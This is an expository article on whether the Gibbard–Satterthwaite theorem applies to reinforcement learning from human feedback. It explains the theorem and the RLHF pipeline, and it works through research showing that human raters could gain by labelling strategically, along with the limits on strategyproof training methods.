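# Does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply to human feedback for AI training?

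## What does the theorem say, and how does human feedback train a model?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. It applies to voting rules that pick one winner from three or more options. If voters may hold any preferences, every such rule either always lets the same person decide or sometimes lets a voter get a result they prefer by casting a false ballot. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, in a quite different way, in a 1975 paper.

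Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI models, especially the language models behind chatbots. People (called raters here, whether paid or not) compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the ones they chose. Raters often disagree, but their choices must produce a single model, much like votes in an election, so AI researchers have cited the theorem as a warning about RLHF. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, covers the two together and notes that raters may label strategically if they believe certain patterns of answers will lead to better results for themselves.

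### An election in which a lie pays

Complaints about strategic voting are about as old as the theory of voting. In 1770, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count to the French Academy of Sciences. It scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters, so with three options, a first place on a ballot is worth two points and a second place one. Condorcet and others objected that voters could gain by misreporting their preferences. According to *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006), Borda replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men".

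Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, show the problem with three voters, three options (a, b and c) and the plurality rule, under which the option with the most first places wins. Ties go to the option that comes earliest in the alphabet. Voter 1 puts a first and voter 2 puts b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes honestly, each option has one first place and the tie-break selects a, her last choice. If she falsely puts b first, b wins by two votes to one, and she prefers b to a.

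Voters can also gain by lying under rules other than plurality, and without help from a tie-break. In the lecture slides *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025) have nine people choose between pizza, burgers and salad by Borda count. Four rank burgers first, then pizza, then salad. Three rank pizza first, then burgers, then salad. The last two rank salad first, then pizza, then burgers. Honest ballots give pizza 12 points, burgers 11 and salad 4. If the four burger voters instead rank pizza last, burgers keep their 11 points, pizza drops to 8, and burgers win. Two liars would be enough, since pizza would then have 10 points, and one would be enough if ties went to burgers.

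By 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson suspected that no voting procedure could rule out strategic voting. They could show a similar result only for a limited class of procedures, which they called majority games. Gibbard later settled the general case.

### The exact statement

Take n voters and a finite set of outcomes. Each voter has a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. A voting rule f takes the rankings that the voters report and returns one outcome. Write $\succ_i$ for voter i's true ranking and $\succ_i'$ for any other ranking that voter i might report instead. Honesty serves voter i at least as well as that particular lie when

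$$f(\succ_1,\dots,\succ_i,\dots,\succ_n)\ \succeq_i\ f(\succ_1,\dots,\succ_i',\dots,\succ_n),$$

that is, when voter i likes the outcome on the left at least as much as the one on the right. A rule is *strategyproof* if this holds for every voter, every true ranking, every lie and every combination of reports from the other voters. Under such a rule no one can ever gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. A rule is *manipulable* if it is not strategyproof.

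A *dictatorial* rule always selects the favourite outcome of one fixed person. A *duple* rule always selects one of two fixed outcomes.

Gibbard (1977) states the theorem precisely in a later paper on a related problem, *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Any scheme that uses ranked ballots, without chance, to select a single outcome is manipulable, dictatorial, or unable to produce more than two outcomes. This holds whether or not the ballots let voters express indifference between outcomes.

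The theorem's count of outcomes includes only those the rule can reach. Conitzer and Walsh state a common textbook variant, in which a rule with at least three options must be manipulable, dictatorial, or "imposing", meaning that some option can never win. This variant is true, but Gibbard's form is stronger. Suppose a ballot lists a hundred options, and ninety-seven of them can never win. The rule is imposing, so the textbook variant implies nothing more about it. Gibbard's form still applies because the other three options can win.

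A voting rule with only two reachable outcomes can avoid manipulation. Under a simple majority vote between x and y, a person who prefers x never gains by voting for y. But having only two outcomes doesn't guarantee honesty. A contrived rule that selects x whenever an odd number of people vote for it is duple but still manipulable, because a supporter of x can sometimes make x win by voting for y.

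The theorem also assumes *unrestricted preferences*, meaning that a person might hold any ranking of the outcomes. Three outcomes allow six strict rankings, and ten allow more than three and a half million. A strategyproof rule has to make honesty the best policy for a person with any of these rankings, whatever rankings the others hold. The theorem depends heavily on this requirement, and the proof might fail for a rule that only had to handle a narrower set of rankings.

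A dictatorship is trivially strategyproof. The dictator gets what she wants by reporting honestly, and no one else can gain by lying because their ballots have no effect. Satterthwaite's version of the theorem, presented in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* (Eichinger, 2009), is therefore an equivalence: with three or more outcomes, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial.

### Procedures without ballots

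Raters in RLHF look at two answers and click on one, rather than ranking candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about ranked ballots, so it does not obviously apply to them. The more general result in Gibbard's 1973 paper therefore matters more here.

That result is about *game forms*. A game form is any procedure that turns people's actions, of whatever kind, into an outcome. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, gives the formal definition: each person i has a set $S_i$ of available actions, or strategies, and the game form is a function

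$$g: S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n \to X$$

from combinations of strategies to a set X of possible outcomes. A strategy could be a ranked ballot. It could just as well be a mark out of ten, a bid, or a thousand clicks on pairs of chatbot answers.

A game form alone does not specify which action counts as honest. So instead of asking whether lying is advantageous, Gibbard asked whether each person has a *dominant* strategy, one that serves her at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. He called a game form straightforward if everyone has a dominant strategy for every ranking of the outcomes that she might hold. A dictator is a player who can force any possible outcome by choosing a suitable strategy. The theorem states that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator. Equivalently, if a game form has at least three possible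 outcomes and no dictator, then at least one person has no dominant strategy for some ranking she might hold.

Approval voting shows how this differs from lying. Each voter approves as many options as she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins, with ties again going to the earlier letter. Suppose a voter prefers a to b and b to c, and eleven other people vote. If five of them approve only a and six approve only b, she should approve only a, which ties a and b at six approvals each and lets a win the tie. If she also approved b, b would win. But if five of the others approve only b and six approve only c, she has to approve b, or c wins. The ballots "a" and "a and b" are both sincere for someone with her preferences, but she cannot know which one to cast until she knows how the others vote.

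The proof runs through an older impossibility theorem, Kenneth Arrow's. Suppose that a game form g has at least three possible outcomes and is straightforward. For each player i and ranking $P_i$, let $\sigma_i(P_i)$ be a dominant strategy for someone with that ranking. Now build a voting rule on top of the game form, one that collects rankings and plays the matching strategies on the voters' behalf:

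$$v(P_1,\dots,P_n) = g(\sigma_1(P_1),\dots,\sigma_n(P_n)).$$

No one can gain by lying to v, since a lie would only make v play a strategy that is no better for the liar. Gibbard next took any two outcomes x and y, moved both to the top of everyone's ranking, and noted which one v selected. He showed that these pairwise results fit together into one collective ranking of all the outcomes, and that this ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. Those conditions include that a unanimous preference prevails and that the collective order of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y. Arrow had already proved that, with three or more options, no method can meet all of his conditions. So the collective ranking has a dictator, who is also a dictator of v and hence of g.

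The theorem about voting follows as a corollary. A voting rule is a game form in which the strategies are rankings. If honest reporting were always best, every voter would have a dominant strategy, so with three or more reachable outcomes, one voter would have to be a dictator.

### How RLHF turns comparisons into a model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts with a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text and has had some further tuning. This model is called a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. It may well respond differently to the same prompt the second time.

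Because of that variability, developers can sample two different responses to the same prompt and have a rater mark the better one. In this reference, an *honest label* is one that marks the response the rater thinks is better. Sometimes raters rank several responses at once, and developers then usually break the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six pairs.

The labels then train a *reward model*, a learned function that assigns a score r to any response. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to labels. It gives the probability that a rater will prefer response y to response y′ as

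$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores counts. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for scores under which the labels that raters actually gave come out as likely as possible. In practice, developers minimise the sum, over all labels, of

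$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the rater chose and $y^-$ the one that the rater rejected. If the current scores already put the chosen response two points ahead, the label adds 0.13 to the sum. If they put it two points behind, the label adds 2.13, and there is much more to gain from changing the scores.

As a simple example, suppose four raters compare two responses to one prompt, and three choose A while one chooses B. The best-fitting score gap is log 3, or about 1.1 points in A's favour, because that makes the formula return 75%. If one of the three had chosen B instead, the gap would be zero. A real reward model is a large neural network that fits many comparisons at once and must also score responses no rater has seen, so the effect of any one label is much harder to trace.

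The formula allows for disagreement, but Halpern and colleagues point out that methods of this kind treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of a truth they all share. The formula has no term for a rater's motive, so it treats a deliberate lie the same way as an accidental click.

Finally, developers train the policy itself to produce responses that score well, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

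$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\ -\ \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the new policy π gives to it, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over prompts and responses. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here averaged over prompts. The number β sets the exchange rate, and a larger β makes drift cheaper. (Many papers write β for the weight on the penalty itself, which turns its meaning upside down.) If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy would be

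$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Training therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the response's score. In the earlier example, if A and B are the only possible responses and the starting model gives them equally often, a gap of log 3 makes the trained model answer A 75% of the time when β is 1 and 90% of the time when β is 2. If that one rater had switched, the model would answer A half the time in both cases. Halpern and colleagues make the related point that when β is large, small errors in the scores can cause large changes in what the model does.

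As of 2026, Halpern and colleagues still present this pipeline as standard, alongside direct preference optimization and Constitutional AI. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI relies on a written list of principles. It is much less certain what share of a frontier model's training now depends on human comparisons rather than automated feedback.

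In Gibbard's terms, the raters are the players and their labels are the strategies. The game form is everything that happens between the labels and the finished model. The *outcome* is whatever the procedure selects and people have preferences about, which in RLHF is usually the policy. This translation is fairly natural, and researchers have formalized a version of it, but there is still much room for debate about whether each condition of the theorem still holds.

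### Manipulable in principle, manipulated in practice

Neither theorem assumes that voters know anything. Under Gibbard's 1977 definition, a scheme is manipulable if there is a "logically possible situation" in which someone manipulates it. Manipulability therefore depends on what could happen under the rule, so a survey of actual voters could not refute it.

Voter 3 in the plurality example shows the difference. Conitzer and Walsh suppose that she knows, or strongly suspects, how the other two will vote. Without that knowledge, she may well vote truthfully for c and end up with a. The rule is still just as manipulable, because a false ballot would have given her a better result, even though she had no way to know it.

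The theorem shows that an opportunity to manipulate exists, but a person needs much more to exploit it. According to Dowding and van Hees, a successful manipulator has to know her own preferences, the preferences of all the other voters, and the technical workings of the voting mechanism. They call these "quite stringent conditions in the real world", and add that successful manipulation is difficult in large populations.

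One of their examples is the 2000 US presidential election, in which some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out. They argue that almost certainly no single Nader supporter could have changed the result by switching. Plurality voting is manipulable, but no individual in that election had the chance to manipulate it in the theorem's sense. The tactical votes for Gore show that people may reason strategically even when they have no such chance.

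A rater also has to care about the outcome to have a reason to label falsely. The theorem considers every ranking that a person might hold, and does not require any actual voter to hold one that gives them a reason to manipulate. A rater who will never use the finished model and does not mind how it behaves has nothing to gain from a false label, even with perfect knowledge of the training process. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people may not manipulate a rule even when they could, and takes Gibbard's result to mean that the rule does not guarantee that people can't manipulate it.

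People arguing about RLHF can easily confuse these things. Raters may have no idea what their labels do to the model, which would be a good reason to expect few strategic labels, but it would not make the training procedure strategyproof. Similarly, a proof that the procedure is manipulable is not evidence that any rater has lied. The table separates the two kinds of condition and gives the question each one raises about RLHF.

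| Condition | What it is needed for | Question for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| At least three reachable outcomes | The theorem to be true of the procedure | What are the outcomes, and how many can training produce? |
| Unrestricted preferences over those outcomes | The theorem to be true of the procedure | Could a rater hold just any ranking of them? |
| One outcome, selected without chance | The theorem to be true of the procedure | Does randomness in training, or in the model's answers, matter? |
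| A stake in the outcome | A rater to act on it | Do raters care how the finished model behaves? |
| Knowledge | A rater to act on it | Can a rater work out which false label would help? |
| Influence | A rater to act on it | Can one rater, or a few, change the finished model? |

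## Has the theorem been proved for RLHF?

The theorem has been proved for a mathematical model of RLHF. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that any training method that never rewards lying could be used to run elections, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits how good such a method can be. The paper also showed ways for raters to gain by lying under two existing methods. This is the strongest case that the theorem applies to RLHF, but it depends a good deal on what the model assumes about raters and their data.

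### Raters with a stake in the result

The model has k raters. Each rater i places a value on every response y to every prompt x, and this value is linear:

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers, called features, that describes the response, and $\theta_i$ lists the weight rater i gives each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If the first feature measures how detailed a response is and the second how warm it is, a rater with weights (1, 0) cares only about detail. Developers know the features but have to learn the weights from labels. The weights also have a maximum overall size, B, which limits how much a rater can care about anything.

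In this model, each rater compares a fixed set of response pairs. An honest rater labels at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula, with her own values in place of the reward model's scores, so she will sometimes mark the response she likes less as better. A dishonest rater picks false weights and labels as a person with those weights would.

The training method receives all the labels, along with a record of who gave which, and returns a policy π. Rater i's utility is

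$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,\pi(x))\big],$$

which is the average value, by her true weights, of the responses that the policy gives. The method is strategyproof if no rater can ever raise her expected utility by labelling with false weights.

This definition covers only lies that fit some set of weights. A real rater could also lie about one prompt and label the rest honestly. Leaving out such lies makes a negative result stronger, because a method that fails against some lies also fails when more are allowed.

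Kleine Buening and colleagues judge a policy by its welfare, the average of all the raters' utilities. They assume the raters are representative of the population whose preferences the developer wants to follow, so they use this average to measure welfare for the whole population.

### Lying by exaggeration

Both methods they manipulated are research methods for raters who disagree. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposes one of them and gives an example of why ordinary RLHF might not be good enough. Half of a population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If developers pool everyone's labels, every pair of options is tied, and a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. So Zhong and colleagues keep each party's labels separate, estimate a reward function for each party, and then combine these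 functions using an explicit rule.

The relevant rule adds up all raters' estimated rewards and picks the policy with the highest total. The method also makes a cautious allowance for estimation error, but this disappears in the examples because they assume enough labels to reveal each rater's weights exactly.

Suppose rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). The policy can give response a, with features (½, ½), or response b, with features (¾, 0). Rater 1 prefers b, which is more detailed, but a has the higher total score across both raters. She can give b the higher total by pretending to dislike warmth and labelling as if her weights were (1, −1).

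| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to rater 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value that rater 1 pretends to see | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The lie makes the method choose b. Rater 1's utility rises from ½ to ¾, while rater 2's falls from ½ to zero.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, rater 1 marks b about 56% of the time when she compares a with b honestly. Rater 2 has a stronger preference the other way and marks a about 62% of the time. To get the result she wants, rater 1 only has to raise her rate to about 68%. This lie makes her preference for b look three times as strong as it is, but it doesn't reverse her ranking.

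This example does not depend on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, since it has only two responses. Zhong and colleagues' method is manipulable even here because it responds to how strong raters' preferences appear, and raters can fake that strength.

The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, picks the policy that gives the worst-off rater the most. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same two responses, but now rater 2 gives detail and warmth a weight of ½ each. Response a is worth ½ to each rater. Response b is worth ¾ to rater 1 and ⅜ to rater 2, so the method chooses a. If rater 1 again pretends to dislike warmth, she appears to get nothing from a. The worst-off rater then appears to do better under b, with ⅜, so the method switches to b.

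### One liar against a hundred

In the first example, the lie lowers total welfare by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one liar can destroy almost all of the welfare the additive method would otherwise achieve.

Their example adds a third feature that no rater cares about. Suppose this feature is how much a response rhymes, and there are 101 raters. With numbers that fit their construction, response a is very detailed and has no warmth or rhyme. Response b rhymes heavily, with a trace of warmth and no detail. A hundred raters care slightly about detail, so a is worth about 0.01 to each of them and b is worth nothing. Rater 1 cares only about warmth, so b is worth 0.01 to her and a is worth nothing. With honest labels, the total is about 1 for a and 0.01 for b, so the method chooses a.

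Rater 1 then labels as if she loved rhyme as much as the model allows, which makes b appear to be worth very slightly more to her than a is worth to the other hundred raters combined. The method therefore chooses b. Total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01, all of which goes to rater 1. Making the trace of warmth smaller can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

The example is valid but quite contrived. The other raters are nearly indifferent, marking *a* only about 50.25% of the time, and it would take around 150,000 labels from a single rater to confidently tell that rate from a coin toss. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming unlimited labels. It also works only if the liar can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. If the hundred raters each cared ten times as much about detail, the total for *a* would be about 10, and rater 1 could not outweigh it with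 any lie the model allows.

The proposition shows that the method does not guarantee protection against even a single liar, but it does not measure how much damage a liar would do in a typical case. Zhong and colleagues accept the method's limitation. In the current version of their paper, they cite the result and say that their analysis assumes non-strategic feedback.

### How an election becomes a training problem

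Someone might still hope to design a better method that raters can't manipulate. Here Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that every strategyproof method has a serious defect. Write $\mathcal{W}(\pi)$ for the welfare of a policy, $\pi^*$ for the best policy, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the method returns. In problems where each rater's favourite response is worth 1 to her, the worst-case loss of any strategyproof method is at least

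$$\mathcal{W}(\pi^*) - \mathcal{W}(\hat\pi) \;\geq\; \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

As a ratio, this means that the method cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare.

The proof is by contradiction. If some strategyproof method always did better than this, one could use it to build a voting rule that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out.

The proof turns any election with k voters and m candidates into an RLHF problem with k raters, a single prompt and m possible responses, one for each candidate. Each response has its own feature, which equals 1 for that response and 0 for all the others. Because the responses share no features, a rater's weights are the values she places on the m responses. Any combination of values is possible, so the raters' preferences are unrestricted.

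Each voter's ranking is then converted into weights. Her first choice is worth 1, and her second is worth 1 − δ, where δ is a tiny positive number. From third place down, the candidate in place j is worth δ(m − j). With four candidates (m = 4) and δ = 0.01, the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0. Each rater therefore values her second choice almost as much as her first, and the rest very little.

The raters label by these weights, we run the training method, and the response it selects wins the election. This procedure takes in rankings and returns one candidate, so it is a voting rule. It must also be strategyproof, because if a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the matching rater could gain by labelling according to that ranking's weights, and we assumed that the training method never allows this.

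The theorem then implies that the voting rule either is dictatorial or can only ever select one of two candidates. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that each case contradicts the assumption that the method always does better than 1/k.

Suppose first that there are ten raters and that rater 1 is a dictator. Rater 1 ranks the responses in the order a, b, c, d, and the other nine rank them b, c, d, a.

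| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to rater 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Value to each of the other nine | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | 9.99 | 8.92 | 0.09 |

The method has to select a, rater 1's favourite, for a total of 1. Response b would have given a total of 9.99, and rater 1 likes it almost as much as a. With k raters, the dictator's choice gives a total of 1 and b gives almost k, so the ratio of the first total to the second approaches 1/k as δ shrinks.

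Suppose the method can only ever select c or d, and all ten raters agree on the ranking a, b, c, d. Its best choice is c, which gives a total welfare of 0.1, when a would have given 10. As δ shrinks, the method's share of the possible welfare approaches zero, which is even worse than under a dictator.

This step needs at least four candidates (m ≥ 4), so that both reachable candidates can rank below second place. Kleine Buening and colleagues write the condition as k ≥ 4, which would mean at least four raters. The error is harmless because the proof can use as many candidates as necessary.

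Any method that always did better than 1/k would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule with no dictator and at least three reachable outcomes, which is impossible. This version of the proof covers methods that always choose the same response for a given set of rankings. Because the labels are random draws, the proof strictly holds only when there are enough of them to reveal everyone's weights. The same appendix extends the argument to rules that involve chance.

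### What a factor of k means

Under this bound, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than half of the best possible welfare with two raters, or more than a tenth of one percent with a thousand. More data doesn't raise these limits, because the proof holds even if the method learns everyone's preferences perfectly.

These figures describe the worst case, in which all the raters but one agree and the method follows the one who disagrees. If all the raters had the same favourite response, a dictatorship would do as well as the optimal policy. In the abstract published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, Kleine Buening and colleagues state that a strategyproof algorithm must do k times worse than the optimal policy "in the worst case". The abstract of their preprint did not include those words.

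Hardly any developer would deliberately let one rater dictate a model's behaviour or limit training to two possible results. The theorem is more useful for what it implies about methods that work well with honest raters. If a method settles on one definite outcome and always secures more than 1/k of the best possible welfare when raters are honest, it must be manipulable, meaning that some rater could, in some situation, gain by lying.

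The bound also covers only the raters' welfare. A company may employ a few hundred raters to train a model for millions of users. If the raters do not resemble the users, we can infer little from 1/k about how well the model serves the public, and users might even be happy with a policy that serves the raters badly.

### From the model to a real training run

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the training method the identity of each label's rater. Standard RLHF pools the labels without using their source. The theorem still covers pooling, because it also applies to methods that don't use all the information they are given. If all the raters label the same comparisons, a pooled method treats them alike, so none of them can be a dictator. The method must then be manipulable in any problem that meets the theorem's other conditions. But the two-rater examples don't carry over directly, because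 they involve methods that estimate each rater's weights separately.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) help fill this gap by studying ordinary pooled RLHF in a related model that also has linear rewards. They prove that when labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater gains by labelling as if her preferences were stronger than they are. Doubling her weights is better for her than honesty, and a larger exaggeration always helps a little more, so no exaggeration is optimal.

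For example, suppose developers pool equal numbers of labels from the two raters who disagreed about warmth, and train a model that gives each response as often as the labels favour it. If both raters are honest, rater 1 picks b 56% of the time and rater 2 picks it 38%, so the model answers b 47% of the time. If rater 1 exaggerates more and more while rater 2 stays honest, her rate approaches 100% and the model's approaches 69%.

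However, Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof in the limit where the noise disappears and raters always mark the response they prefer. A rater who already marks b every time cannot exaggerate a preference for it. This doesn't contradict the proof about elections, because their trained model still varies its answers at random, and allowing randomness changes which rules can be strategyproof. The argument that ordinary RLHF can be manipulated therefore depends partly on what counts as an honest label, and on whether the outcome is one definite response or a mixture.

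Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that every rater has a stake in how the trained AI behaves. In their model, the same weights determine how an honest rater labels and how much she benefits from the AI's behaviour. They suggest that raters might misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives that favour their own views. That could well describe a political activist who volunteers to rate chatbot answers. It fits less well with a paid rater who applies written guidelines and never uses the chatbot, since her labels may reveal nothing about what she wants. Because the model assumes that raters have a stake, its theorems can't be evidence that they do.

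The proof constructs RLHF problems that meet the theorem's conditions. This is enough to support a claim about every possible method, because a method that is strategyproof for all RLHF problems must also be strategyproof for the single-prompt elections. But the proof doesn't show that a particular company's data contain such a problem.

The most demanding part of the construction is that each response has a separate feature. Suppose instead that three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The third response's value is always halfway between the other two, so no rater can like it best. Only two of the six strict rankings are possible, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies. Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the possible problems to design a median-based method that is approximately strategyproof.

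It isn't clear which case is closer to real language models. Zhong and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pretrained model's internal representation of a prompt and response, which typically contains thousands of numbers. With that many features, those of four responses to one prompt could easily be independent enough for raters with linear rewards to rank the responses in any order. But a language model can produce far more responses than it has features, so linear rewards could not produce every possible ranking of all of them. The elections in the proof also have just one prompt, so choosing a policy means choosing one response. A real policy has to answer every prompt users might send, and raters would need preferences over whole policies.

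## What are the outcomes in RLHF, and are there at least three?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem only covers procedures that can reach at least three outcomes. Whether RLHF meets this condition depends on what counts as an outcome, because raters compare responses but training produces a model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can state preferences about one kind of thing while the procedure chooses between things of another kind. It considers several options for AI, including single responses, probability distributions over responses, and all the possible settings of a neural network, a set it calls "conceptually intractable".

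The outcome of RLHF could be the best response to one prompt, the reward function, the whole policy, or the model's stance on a single yes-or-no question. In each case, we can count the reachable outcomes by fixing the response pairs and the type of reward model, then asking how many different results the labels could produce.

### Responses, reward functions and policies

Suppose the outcome is the highest-scoring response to one prompt. If raters compare four responses and the reward model can give each one any score, all four are possible outcomes, because a response will score highest if every rater prefers it.

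A more rigid reward model can prevent some responses from ever winning outright. If it scores responses only by length, it can rank either longer or shorter ones higher, so out of a hundred responses, only the longest and the shortest could win outright. In general, a response can win outright under a linear reward model only if its features are not a weighted average of the other responses' features. Real language models have thousands of features, so this condition would rarely exclude any of a handful of responses. Halpern and colleagues describe it as common for developers to train the features along with the scoring layer, which loosens the restriction further.

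If the outcome is the reward function, a single pair of responses is enough to produce three outcomes. Two raters who compare A with B can both choose A, disagree, or both choose B, and the fitted gap between A's score and B's is then positive, zero or negative. Ten raters could produce eleven different reward functions. This assumes that developers limit the scores, because the best-fitting gap is infinite when raters are unanimous. Reward functions that differ by the same constant for every response to a prompt should count as one outcome, because only the gaps between scores matter.

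A rater seems to have no reason to care about the reward function for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want to influence the policy, and contrast this with earlier work in which raters cared about the estimated rewards. Whether we treat policies or reward functions as the outcomes hardly affects how many there are, because each set of score gaps leads to a different policy if training reaches the exact optimum. The two raters above can therefore produce a model that mostly answers A, one that answers A half the time, or one that mostly answers B.

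The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of prompts. If each prompt has two possible answers, two prompts allow four deterministic policies and twenty allow more than a million. A reward model's scores are linked across prompts, so some combinations of answers may be unreachable, but the model would have to be extremely inflexible to leave only two policies. If the outcome is the policy, RLHF easily meets the three-outcome condition.

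That alone does not bring RLHF under the theorem, which also assumes that a rater could rank the outcomes in any order. In the two-rater example, a rater who judges a policy by the average value of its answers cannot like the half-and-half policy best of the three.

### Why one yes-or-no question escapes

Suppose the raters' labels determine only whether a chatbot answers yes or no to one question, by majority vote. A rater who wants it to answer yes can't gain by voting no, however the others vote.

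This works because an extra vote for yes can never change the result from yes to no. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for yes has the same property and is also strategyproof. With two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025, *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*). This follows from a theorem Kenneth May published in 1952.

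Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same property to design a strategyproof method for many two-way choices at once, but the method relies on assumptions about how people's preferences over the separate choices relate to one another.

Even a yes-or-no question can have three outcomes, so the exception for two outcomes doesn't always cover it. A chatbot asked about a controversial law could say yes, say no, or set out the arguments on both sides. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to such a question, since any one answer will leave out relevant considerations. If training determines how often the model says yes, each possible frequency is a separate outcome, so there are many more than three.

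Having only two outcomes also doesn't by itself stop raters from gaining by exaggerating, as the additive method in Kleine Buening and colleagues' two-response example showed. Under majority rule, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating because the result doesn't depend on how strongly she seems to prefer a response.

### Does it help to have a great many outcomes?

Some researchers doubt that strategyproofness matters much for RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that RLHF differs from an election in ways that change which results from voting theory are useful. They treat each prompt-response pair as an alternative, so there are infinitely many alternatives, and each rater sees only a few. An election picks a winner from a fixed list, whereas RLHF learns a function that can score responses no rater has seen.

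Some criteria for voting rules therefore have no clear meaning in RLHF. One is that an option should win if most voters rank it first, which is hard to apply when the procedure doesn't pick a winner. Dai and Fleisig make a weaker claim about strategyproofness, calling it "a less pressing concern" when there are very many alternatives and the result is a scoring rule rather than a single winner.

The theorem requires at least three outcomes and sets no upper limit, so a large number of possible responses doesn't prevent it from applying. For example, a strategyproof voting rule might be able to select any of a million responses. In some elections, every voter ranks three of them, x, y and z, above all the others, and all voters agree on the order of the rest. A strategyproof rule that can select any option never picks an option if every voter prefers some other option, so the winner must be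 x, y or z. For these elections, the rule is a strategyproof rule with three outcomes, so by the theorem it must have a dictator.

A version of the theorem also holds for infinite sets of outcomes, as Barberà and Peleg (1990) proved in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*. It applies even if everyone's preferences are continuous, meaning roughly that very similar outcomes are about equally good for a given person. Continuity is a natural assumption for policies, since changing a response's probability by a millionth should hardly matter to anyone.

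Dai and Fleisig's point is more plausible as a claim about practice. A rater who has seen only a few dozen of the endless possible responses may not know which false label would help her. They also cite research on a simpler learning problem, where about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the result substantially.

### When the result is a ranking

Their other point, that RLHF produces scores and not a winner, needs a different answer. Economists have studied whether rules that turn voters' rankings into one collective ranking can be strategyproof, and that research is a good place to start.

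Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so there are enough outcomes for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. But people may not be able to hold every possible preference over those six rankings. Someone who ranks the responses a, b, c would presumably like that collective ranking best and c, b, a least. To define when a lie would benefit her, we also need to know how she compares the other four rankings.

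The usual answer is the Kemeny distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. For this voter, b, a, c is at distance 1 and c, a, b is at distance 2, so she prefers the first. According to Athanasoglou and colleagues, the first to study incentives in this setting were Walter Bossert and Ton Storcken in 1992. They proved an impossibility result, but it required that neither individuals nor coordinated groups could gain by lying, and it relied on a rather technical extra condition.

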